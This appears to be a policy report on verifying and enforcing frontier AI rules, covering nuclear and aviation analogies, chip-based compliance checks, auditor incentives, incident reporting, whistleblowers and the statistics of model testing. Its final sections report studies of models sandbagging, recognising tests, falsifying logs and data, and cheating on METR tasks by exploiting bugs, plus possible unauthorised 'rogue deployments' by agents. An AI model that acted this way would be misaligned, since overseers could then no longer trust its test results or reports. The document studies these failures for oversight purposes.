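3. Inspectors compare the records with what they find. They weigh and sample material, and use seals and cameras to detect movements between visits.
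4. If the agency's board finds that a state has not complied, it reports the state to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

The IAEA's safeguards depend on measurement. The agency counts 8 kilograms of plutonium as a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb. At a plant that processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, a measurement error of 1% would come to 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and access to the site.

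A state's declarations don't help inspectors find material it leaves out. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while under International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards, and inspectors learned its extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. The IAEA then drew up an additional protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in the states that accept it.

Referral doesn't guarantee a result either. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the Security Council imposed its first sanctions on Iran that December. The board had also reported North Korea in 1993, but North Korea later left the treaty and tested a bomb in 2006. Any permanent member of the Council can also veto sanctions.

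The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty doesn't require the five states it recognises as nuclear powers to put all their material under safeguards. They choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. The United States and China are among the five, and both have a veto on the UN Security Council. A close copy of this regime for AI would be weakest in those two countries, where it would matter most.

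### How civil aviation works

Civil aviation relies less on a central body. The 1944 Chicago Convention created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which has 193 member states and adopts standards for aircraft, crews, airports and accident investigation. A state that can't meet a standard must tell ICAO how its own rules differ.

Each state certifies its own aircraft and pilots. Other states must recognise those certificates if the requirements behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum standards. ICAO checks whether a state has the laws, inspectors and procedures to supervise its airlines, and publishes the results. It doesn't normally inspect the airlines themselves.

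ICAO can't ground an unsafe airline, but other countries can refuse to let it in. In June 2015 ICAO published a serious safety concern about Thailand's supervision of its airlines. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lowered its rating of Thailand that December, which prevented Thai airlines from opening new routes to the United States. Thailand re-examined its airlines, and ICAO withdrew the warning in October 2017. The FAA didn't restore its rating until 2025.

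Refusing landing rights works because an international airline makes its money by landing in other countries, where officials can see the plane. A country can also refuse landing rights without a vote at the Security Council.

### Which features carry over to AI

| Feature | In nuclear safeguards or aviation | For frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | Inspectors weigh plutonium | They could count chips but not copies of a model |
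| Declared sites | States list nuclear facilities | States could list large data centres, but the building doesn't reveal what the chips are computing |
| An agreed danger level | 8 kilograms of plutonium | None |
| Audits of national supervision | ICAO audits each state | Possible now, where a state has a supervisor |
| Refusal by other states | Countries turn airlines away | Works for models that developers run themselves, but poorly for published weights |

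Nuclear accounting can reveal a theft because stolen plutonium is missing from the store. If someone copies a model's weights, the original is still there, so the records still balance. The chips used to train the model are the closest equivalent to plutonium. They are scarce, only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, and a copy of a file can't replace them.

ICAO's audits of states are the easiest to adapt to AI. Without seeing any model weights, auditors could check whether a country has an authority with enough staff, whether it can get a developer's records and whether it investigates incidents. Trager and colleagues proposed such a system in 2023, in which an international body would certify countries and members would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. The main difficulty is that an AI body would lack technical standards like those ICAO audits against,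 so it would have to certify that a country supervised its developers well without knowing what level of safety they should meet.

### Checking what another country trains

Suppose two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10^26 operations without an outside evaluation. An Nvidia H100 chip, introduced in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a developer might achieve 40% of that in practice. With 30,000 chips, the training would take

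10^26 / (30,000 × 0.4 × 10^15) ≈ 8.3 million seconds

or about 96 days. A site of that size is hard to hide from satellites and electricity companies. But it could equally be running a chatbot for millions of customers, and newer chips would do the same work in a smaller building.

In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit described a way to check what chips had been used for. The chips would occasionally save a record of the weights being trained, and the developer would give inspectors a log of the training. Inspectors would check the log against the records and rerun a few short segments of the training to confirm that the log was genuine. A developer could not easily pass off a forbidden run as a permitted one. The method requires chips whose records can be trusted, and a place where inspectors can do the checks without either country being able to steal the other's model.

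*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to check whether countries are complying with an agreement on AI work that uses thousands of advanced chips. One relies on security features inside the chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to them, and three on people, including whistleblowers. A state that defeated one approach might still be caught by another. The researchers conclude that countries could eventually verify compliance with these approaches, but some of the technology doesn't exist yet, and nobody has tested the approaches against a state determined to cheat.

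Verification becomes much more intrusive as the threshold falls. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of superintelligence, published a draft treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations. The treaty would cover any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which might cost half a million dollars. Inspectors could plausibly monitor a few hundred huge data centres, but many universities and small companies could afford a cluster of 16 such chips. A high threshold avoids this problem but misses dangerous abilities that developers add with modest computing power after the main training.

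Even perfect chip monitoring would show only how much computation a developer used and perhaps what it was for. Inspectors would still need to test the model's capabilities separately.

### Using market access instead of a treaty

Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, objects that a worldwide agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He argues that the EU and the US could hold the leading developers to existing law now, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. The EU can enforce its law even against foreign companies that offer models there. If companies find it easier to run one process worldwide than two, the European rule may become the global one. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect".

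How much a rule in one place benefits people elsewhere depends on what the rule requires. Suppose a foreign developer earns €10 billion a year worldwide, including €2 billion in the EU, and the EU requires an outside test that costs €20 million. The developer will pay for the test to keep its European business. It only has to test the model once, so customers everywhere benefit.

Suppose the EU demands a three-month launch delay while the developer improves its safeguards. Waiting everywhere could cost the developer €2.5 billion, but waiting only in the EU would cost €500 million, so it will probably launch elsewhere first. The model will then be able to attack European computers from abroad, even though Europeans can't yet buy it.

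Companies have responded to European rules both by complying and by withholding products. Italy's privacy authority blocked ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI restored the service about four weeks later with new privacy notices and age checks. Meta instead refused to license some of its image-processing Llama models to people and companies based in the EU. Market access is therefore a better way to spread tests and paperwork than to spread expensive restraint.

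The threat of exclusion from a market also has little force between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. The leading American developers don't officially offer their services in China, so the Chinese government can't threaten to exclude them.

Openly released models are the hardest case. In January 2025 Italy's privacy authority also acted against DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, whose chatbot disappeared from Italian app stores. But the authority's order could not recall DeepSeek's R1 model, because the company had already published the weights. Anyone in Italy could still download them, and Microsoft had begun offering R1 on its own cloud service.

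Regulators still have some influence over open models. They can act against the websites that host the weights and the cloud companies that run them. Customers such as banks will also want suppliers that comply with the law, which gives a developer that hopes to sell them services a reason to comply. But a criminal can use a copy from an unregulated website, and a developer with no European business has little to lose by not complying.

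Restricting chips works earlier, because it can prevent or delay the training of a model that nobody could later recall. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, including chips Chinese customers rent in other countries' data centres. But these restrictions give Chinese officials a reason to treat American safety proposals as a way to hold China back, which makes it harder to agree on the inspections a shared standard would need.

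## Auditors, incident reports and whistleblowers

A breach can lead to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost certificate only if someone outside the company learns about it. An auditor or a government test may reveal the breach, the law may require the developer to report it, or an employee may speak up.

| Route | What outsiders see | Who controls access | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit | Documents, staff, records or the model, depending on the terms | Usually the developer | Anything outside the scope, redacted, or that the auditor had no time to read |
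| Government testing | What the model does in officials' tests | The developer in the United States; the Commission can insist in the EU | How the company behaves, and any model it doesn't submit |
| Mandatory incident report | Events that meet a legal definition | The developer, which first decides whether an event qualifies | Near misses, and incidents the developer never noticed |
| Disclosure by staff | Whatever an employee knows and is willing to tell | The employee | What the employee doesn't know or can't prove |

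A developer with something to hide can narrow the scope of an audit, refuse access to its model, decide that an event doesn't qualify as a reportable incident, or make its staff afraid to talk.

### What an auditor can check

An auditor can check a developer's documents, its conduct or its model. For Alder, the invented developer that promised an outside hacking test and then skipped it, each check would find something different. An auditor who read only the documents would find a clear framework with a 5% limit, and might praise it. An auditor who checked conduct would ask for the outside laboratory's report and learn that there wasn't one. An auditor who tested the model would find that it broke into the network in 12% of attempts, but wouldn't learn whether Alder's executives had known that.

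METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed part of an Anthropic risk report in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). It had no complaint about how Anthropic presented the available evidence, but it recommended larger and better-worded surveys of how staff use the company's models, along with other evidence that would give earlier warning of rapid progress. A reviewer can spot weak reasoning this way, but it is much harder to spot evidence the company left out without access to its internal information.

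| Access | What the outsider gets | What the outsider can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Public documents | Published frameworks and reports | Whether the company published what it promised |
| Customer access | The released model, with its safeguards | What ordinary users can make it do |
| Special model access | A model before release, or with safeguards switched off | What a determined attacker might do with it |
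| Internal documents and interviews | Unpublished results and answers from staff | Whether the public account matches the internal one |
| Employee-like access | Internal tools, an office and everyday contact with staff | Whether people follow the rules when no audit is due |

Wang and colleagues scored the 2023 White House commitments using only public documents, so they couldn't tell secrecy from inaction. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR received more direct access to non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and more editorial independence, than it had before. METR judged that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small but not robust "rogue deployments", in which the agents run without permission.

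### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic committed to stronger outside assessment, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-level access. On 15 October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had started work.

Six METR employees received company hardware, office space and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may describe what kind of material it removed and say whether it agrees with the redactions.

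METR is so far the only evaluator with this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, which relays a TechCrunch report, describes two lower tiers. Middle-tier evaluators see less than METR but, like METR, can publish without approval. Bottom-tier evaluators, including the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. Readers told that an outsider "reviewed" a model therefore need to know which terms applied, because a bottom-tier evaluator may not be free to publish bad findings.

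Anthropic compares the arrangement to the resident examiners whom regulators place in large banks. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established practice. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. His point about numbers seems right, although six people who can follow up a suspicion may find more than sixty who see only documents prepared for them. A bigger flaw in the comparison is that a bank can't ask its examiners to leave, whereas no law requires Anthropic to let METR stay.

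Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, said that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Hugging Face has an interest in the matter, since Anthropic says the two companies are in early discussions about evaluation work.

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements don't give them the employee-level access that Altman pledged. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention the pledge. Mowshowitz thinks they plausibly do satisfy the accord, which requires much less than the pledge. He hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access.

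Both companies have therefore taken concrete steps within about two months of a voluntary promise, and before the accord's 31 December deadline for hiring an auditor. Only Anthropic has clearly provided the kind of access that both chief executives promised.

### When the audited company chooses and pays

A company that can choose its auditor can choose a lenient one, and an auditor that wants to be hired again may soften its report without being asked. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR has said in earlier reports that it takes no payment from developers for evaluations, though it has accepted free access and computing credits. Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, is harder to judge because it is far too large to depend on Anthropic, but since December 2025 the two have had a partnership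 to sell services built on Anthropic's models.

The best evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 the state has required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors who measure their emissions and report to the regulator every year. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different system there in a two-year trial, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

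The old system had sensible rules. Auditors needed technical qualifications, had to be recertified every two years, couldn't audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for an inaccurate report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

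The trial covered 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers assigned about half of them (233) at random to a new system with four parts:

1. The researchers picked each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings. The researchers call these visits *back-checks*.
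4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants still under the old system. Auditors there had reported 7% of readings for suspended particles, an air pollutant, as above the legal limit, but the colleges found 59% above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings under the old system falsely showed compliance, compared with about 5% under the new one. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly at the plants in the new one, so the difference came from their incentives rather than from better auditors.

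Pollution also fell. About six months after the last audits, average readings at plants in the new system were 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants, or about a fifth of the typical spread between readings. The fall was mostly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, and capping the most extreme readings reduced the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14.

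The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed, because almost all the improvement came from the dirtiest plants. These plants had the most to fear from an honest report, since Gujarat's regulator mostly reserved closing plants and cutting off their electricity for them. Better audits changed conduct mainly where a serious penalty was likely.

The trial can't show which of the four parts mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, though, which suggests the bonus helped. The trial also lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that auditors and back-checkers might eventually collude. The regulator was still convinced enough to change its rules in 2015. The new guidelines required random assignment, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, and a second check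 of auditors' work, according to EPIC India.

### California regulates the auditors

California passed two laws on AI auditors in September 2026, and neither changes who chooses or pays them.

SB 813 creates *independent verification organisations*, auditors that the state has recognised as expert in assessing AI risks. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write the criteria. A developer must not control its auditor, and may pay it a market-rate fee but not one that depends on the result. The agency must have procedures for suspending an auditor over conflicts of interest, misleading reports or poor security. Each recognised auditor will send the agency and the legislature an annual report on its methods and any relevant changes in its funding.

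*Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the bill's sponsor, calls this a "first-in-the-nation framework" for independent assessment. But the act expressly states that no developer has to hire one of these auditors. Developers would do so mainly for their reputation, and perhaps in case of a lawsuit. In a suit over harm from a model, an audit to a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. The Cato Institute had asked, about the White House accord, whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and this rule partly answers that question for California.

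AB 1405 sets up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From then on, nobody may sell or conduct an audit covered by the act without registering, according to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must sign and date a statement that they followed the act, and must refuse work where a financial or business tie could impair their judgment. They can't negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft would have barred them from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final digest mentions no such ban. Anyone can report an auditor's misconduct, and the agency can remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General.

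A developer could use a Californian auditor for the annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028, so the two states' laws might be more useful together than separately.

Compared with Gujarat, current AI arrangements lack most of what the trial tested.

| Feature of the Gujarat trial | Frontier AI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Someone other than the audited firm picks the auditor | Missing |
| A central fund pays | Missing; Illinois and SB 813 only forbid fees that depend on the result |
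| Someone repeats a sample of the auditor's work | Not required, though several evaluators may examine the same developer |
| Auditors earn more for accuracy | Missing |
| A regulator can punish what the audit reveals | Partly; states can penalise some breaches, but the accord's auditors report to the company's own board |

Some of these features would be hard to copy. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of organisations can evaluate a frontier model well, so a random draw would often pick the same few. An evaluator also needs months to learn how a developer works, and Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need that kind of learning period. Accuracy bonuses would be harder still, because no instrument measures the true risk from a model in the way that two colleges can measure the same chimney and compare numbers.

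A central fund looks more practical. New York already plans to charge developers for the office that will supervise them, and a state could collect audit fees in the same way. The state could also pay a second evaluator to repeat a sample of tests.

METR's defenders could fairly argue that it doesn't need any of this, because its reputation for honesty is its main asset. The argument is weaker for a large consultancy that sells many other services, and Duflo and colleagues note that in the United States, reputation hasn't reliably kept reporting honest even in markets with very few auditors.

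### Government testing

Unlike most private auditors, government testers don't depend on the developer's fees, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons or cyberattacks to judge whether a model's answer is dangerous. But they usually examine the model, not the company. A test may show that a model can help an attacker without revealing that the developer's staff had warned about it.

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026) explains that the voluntary reviews under the federal order of June 2026 give officials only limited access to a model for a short period before release. Officials may therefore learn nothing about the months when the company was already using the model internally.

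BBB National Programs distinguishes this sort of review from accountability, which also requires standards, transparency and a way to compare a company's conduct with its commitments. The organisation has an interest in the argument because it runs self-regulation schemes for industry and recommends more of them for AI, but the distinction still holds. Officials who find a problem in a voluntary test can warn the developer, but the arrangement itself gives them no power to make it act, whereas the EU's AI Office has that power.

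### What counts as an incident, and when the clock starts

A mandatory reporting rule requires developers to report incidents without being asked, which seems to solve the problem of access. How much the reports reveal depends on which events the rule covers and when the reporting period starts.

California's SB 53 mostly defines a critical safety incident by the injury it causes. The EU's code of practice also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of a model's weights. The table shows how each would probably treat the same events.

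| Event | California, SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody is hurt | No report | Within 5 days |
| An escaped agent causes a patient's death | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if more people are in imminent danger | Within 10 days |
| An agent breaks into a company and does modest damage | Usually no report | Within 5 days if the breach is serious |
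| A filter stops an agent just before it escapes | Usually no report | No report |

SB 53 requires a developer to report stolen model weights only after someone has been hurt. This is the oddest omission from California's list of reportable incidents, because nobody can recall the weights and the authorities would want to know about the theft before it hurts anyone.

Suppose an agent escapes on day 0 and disables a clinic's computers, injuring a patient. On day 4 an automatic alarm records unusual traffic, and an engineer dismisses it as a fault. On day 20 the clinic calls, and the security team connects the two events. On day 30 the company's lawyers conclude that this was a critical safety incident.

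California's 15 days run from "discovery". If that means day 20, the report is due on day 35. If the company can argue that it discovered a *critical safety incident* only when its lawyers said so on day 30, the report is due on day 45. New York's 72 hours start when the developer has reason to believe that an incident happened. That is probably day 20, which makes the report due by day 23, though an official might even argue that the 72 hours started on day 4. New York's rule, the later of the two, is stricter because its deadline is shorter and because a company can't extend it by taking longer over the legal analysis.

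Either rule gives developers a reason not to look for incidents, because a company with excellent monitoring will find and report more of them and appear more dangerous than a careless rival. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to describe in their frameworks how they identify incidents. It also lets members of the public report incidents, so the clinic could notify the state directly if it knew that an AI model was responsible.

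Aviation encourages pilots to report near misses by protecting those who do. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which removes their names. If the violation was unintentional and the pilot reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator normally waives the penalty. NASA receives around 100,000 reports a year, and most describe events in which nobody was hurt. SB 53 offers developers no comparable protection. A developer that voluntarily reported its near misses would be giving the Attorney General evidence, so its lawyers would probably advise against it.

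More reports would also need more people to read them. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that California still has to decide, among other things, how to sort incident information by urgency.

### Staff who speak up

An employee can reveal what an audit missed or what the company decided not to report. The Alder engineer who was supposed to book the outside laboratory knows that nobody did. Whether the engineer tells anyone depends on what might happen to them if they do.

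In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the terms after the report. Laws in California and the EU now protect some whistleblowers, but in quite different ways.

| | California, SB 53 | EU, Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Almost anyone who learned of a breach through work, including contractors, trainees, job applicants and former staff |
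| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | A breach of EU law, including the AI Act since August 2026 |
| Whom they can tell | The Attorney General, federal authorities, or certain managers and colleagues | The company or an authority, and the public in limited circumstances |
| If the employer punishes them | Once the employee shows a link, the employer must prove that it had other, legitimate reasons | The employer must prove that it had other reasons |

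SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to update the person who used it every month.

The main criticism of California's protection is that it covers so few people. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. For example, a programmer who maintains the test computers might notice that a test never ran but not be protected for reporting it, because assessing risk isn't part of the job.

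"Illusion" slightly overstates the problem, because California's general labour law already protects any employee who reports suspected lawbreaking to the government. The programmer could rely on that law if skipping the test violated Alder's framework, and therefore SB 53. But an employee of Birch, which promised less, would have no violation to report. That employee would need SB 53's protection for people who report dangers that break no law, and it covers only the small group of employees with safety duties. Generally, neither law covers contractors, who do some of the industry's testing.

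EU law protects many more people but covers a narrower subject. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act doesn't apply to a model under test. If they are right, an employee who reports an insecure test may not be reporting a breach, although the EU's whistleblower directive also covers conduct that defeats the purpose of EU rules. Most staff of the leading American developers work in the United States, where a European law against dismissal may do little to protect them. They can still send the AI Office an anonymous tip through the encrypted channel it opened in November 2025.

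Whistleblower protection is less straightforward for embedded evaluators, since METR's staff see what Anthropic's employees see but aren't employed by Anthropic. Starting in 2029, AB 1405 will prohibit registered auditors from retaliating against their own staff, which would protect a junior auditor who reported that their firm had softened a finding.

Neither California nor the EU pays whistleblowers. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays 10% to 30% of the money it collects to people whose information leads to a large penalty. Even at 30%, the award from one maximum SB 53 penalty would be $300,000, which may be much less than a senior researcher's shares are worth. An employee who reports a frontier developer is therefore likely to lose money, even if the law works as intended and the employer never retaliates.

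## What testing a model can and cannot show

Even an honest evaluator with full access to a developer can report only what the model's test results support. Developers promise to test, the state laws require them to publish their results, and a standard with a performance threshold would set a number to compare those results against. All three policy tools therefore rely on a model's behavior in tests to predict its behavior in use.

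### What a clean result supports

Suppose testers ask a model 300 times for help with something dangerous, and it refuses every time. If the model gives in with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of *n* refusals in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

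If a model completes 300 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 1%, because a model that fails 1% of the time would still pass all 300 about one time in 20. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the test can't show that. If it is near 1%, 10 million uses would produce about 100,000 failures.

| Clean trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures that this allows in 10 million uses |
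|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 1,000,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 100 |

The exact numbers of trials for the first three rows are 29, 299 and 2,995, according to *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems.

Small tests can still give good evidence about common failures. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, uses the example of AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests. A model with a failure rate of 1% would have only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. That chance rises to 59% if the failure rate is 0.1%, so a clean result is only weak evidence against rarer failures. These may matter most, because even one answer in 10,000 that helps somebody build a weapon could be too many.

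Showing that a new model is safer than the last one takes even more trials. If the failure rate has fallen from 1% to 0.5%, a test the size of AdvBench has a 23% chance of detecting the improvement. Kaur calculates that raising that chance to 80% would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

Some published results don't allow even this calculation. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported 0% may be rounded, and that nobody can calculate a bound without the number of trials. Developers also count different things. In the results the paper examined, OpenAI counted repeated attempts at one task, while Anthropic counted tasks and allowed 30 attempts at each.

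### When the 3/*n* bound is too low

The bound assumes the trials are independent. But testers often write a few templates and vary the wording, so a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. Suppose the 300 prompts come from 12 templates with 25 versions each, and the results within a template have a correlation of 0.1. A standard correction divides the number of trials by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1, or 3.4. The 300 prompts then provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

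Anthropic's published results for Claude 2, an early model, show how easily readers can lose track of what a test counts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts, 1,640 in all. It reported that four prompts produced a response more harmful than a fixed refusal, but didn't report how many of the responses were harmful. Kaur argues that the rate per response would be more useful than the published rate per prompt, because users receive responses.

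The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two well-known benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) with 9,089 questions from ordinary users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the users' questions. A test of harmful requests should differ from ordinary use, though. A comparison with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

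Testing with random prompts can also underestimate how often a model will fail, because attackers don't choose prompts at random. They keep trying until one works, and then they can repeat or share it. A failure that testers would see once in a million random prompts could happen thousands of times in a week.

Finally, a count of zero covers only the kinds of failure that the testers looked for and could recognise. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) describes a way to bound the chance that the next use will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet. The number of kinds seen exactly once is a useful clue, since a high number suggests that others remain unseen. The researchers tested their method on 4,961 recorded coding sessions. They drew 3,000 at random, repeated this 1,000 times and compared the calculated bound with the true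 figure. Like the simpler bound, this one applies to future sessions only if they resemble the recorded ones.

### A test gives a lower bound on ability

A capability test gives a *lower bound* on what a model can do. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers know it can do so, but if it fails, they may have given it poor instructions, too little time or the wrong tools. A developer can therefore prove that its model has crossed a danger threshold by showing that it passes a test, but can't prove that the model is below the threshold just because it fails one.

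Testers can learn more from a failed attempt to draw out a dangerous ability if they first try their method on a model known to have it. In an illustration with invented rates, Kaur supposes that a team of experts draws out the dangerous behaviour 90% of the time from dangerous models and 10% of the time from models that pose an acceptable risk. If the team fails with a new model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall ninefold. Kaur calculates that it would take about 4,400 prompts from a fixed list, all without a failure by the model, to provide as much evidence about a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts. Developers often have suitable comparison models, but almost none publish how well their methods work on them.

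A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected when testers instructed it to, but this doesn't show that it would do so without instruction. To look for unprompted sandbagging in Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another of its models read 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from Opus 4.6's dangerous-capability tests. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit sandbagging, according to a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. By the 3/*n* rule, sandbagging that the reviewers could recognise probably affected less than 0.3% of transcripts, but the check can't estimate how often the model sandbagged in ways they couldn't recognise.

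### Models that recognise a test

A model might behave better when its reasoning identifies the situation as a test. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI found early evidence of such recognition in OpenAI's o3 model. In tests of whether o3 behaved as intended, the share of runs in which its written reasoning mentioned such a test rose from 2% to 20.6% over one part of its training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) restates those figures and adds that this recognition affected how often the finished model misbehaved.

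They also describe a test of whether the model would falsify a log. Late in that stage of training, it misbehaved in 95.2% of runs, and its reasoning mentioned grading or oversight in 54.9%. In the released version, the figures were 0.7% and 2.7%. The model may have become honest, or it may have stopped putting such reasoning into words, and the researchers can't yet tell which.

The rates for newer models are higher. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that when Apollo tested a near-final version of the model, its reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting and 50.6% at the highest. The earlier GPT-5.5 reached 27.7% at the first setting. Anthropic also called the rates for its Mythos 5 model significant, and said the model didn't always express this awareness in words.

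Written reasoning therefore gives a minimum estimate of how often models notice that they are being tested. To estimate a maximum, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rank a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three developers of closed models did better than its predecessors. These results give a maximum because a model that can tell the difference when asked may not think about it otherwise. This assumes that the models answered honestly, which nobody has checked.

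It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment in which researchers adjusted Claude Sonnet 4.5 internally so that it was less likely to mention being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more often. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other work from 2026 in which models that said they were being tested behaved much the same as usual. Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, since it may do something in a simulation only because nothing there is real.

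A low failure rate in testing may reveal little about a model's behaviour in real use if the model can recognise the test. In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, and in none of 20,000 runs in which the prompt explained the harm that false data would do. Those 20,000 runs give an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of falsification with that prompt. But Apollo had only three days for testing and found that Astra often recognised the tests, so it concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model either way. More runs of the same test wouldn't have helped, because the doubt was about whether the test resembled real use. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that, on another occasion, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the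 test.

### One model, three scores

METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June to estimate its *time horizon*. A model's time horizon is the length of software task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden strategies instead of solving the task. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored those attempts.

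Suppose a standard allowed a developer to release a model only if its time horizon was below 24 hours.

| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval | Result under a 24-hour limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Release allowed |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Release blocked |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Release blocked |

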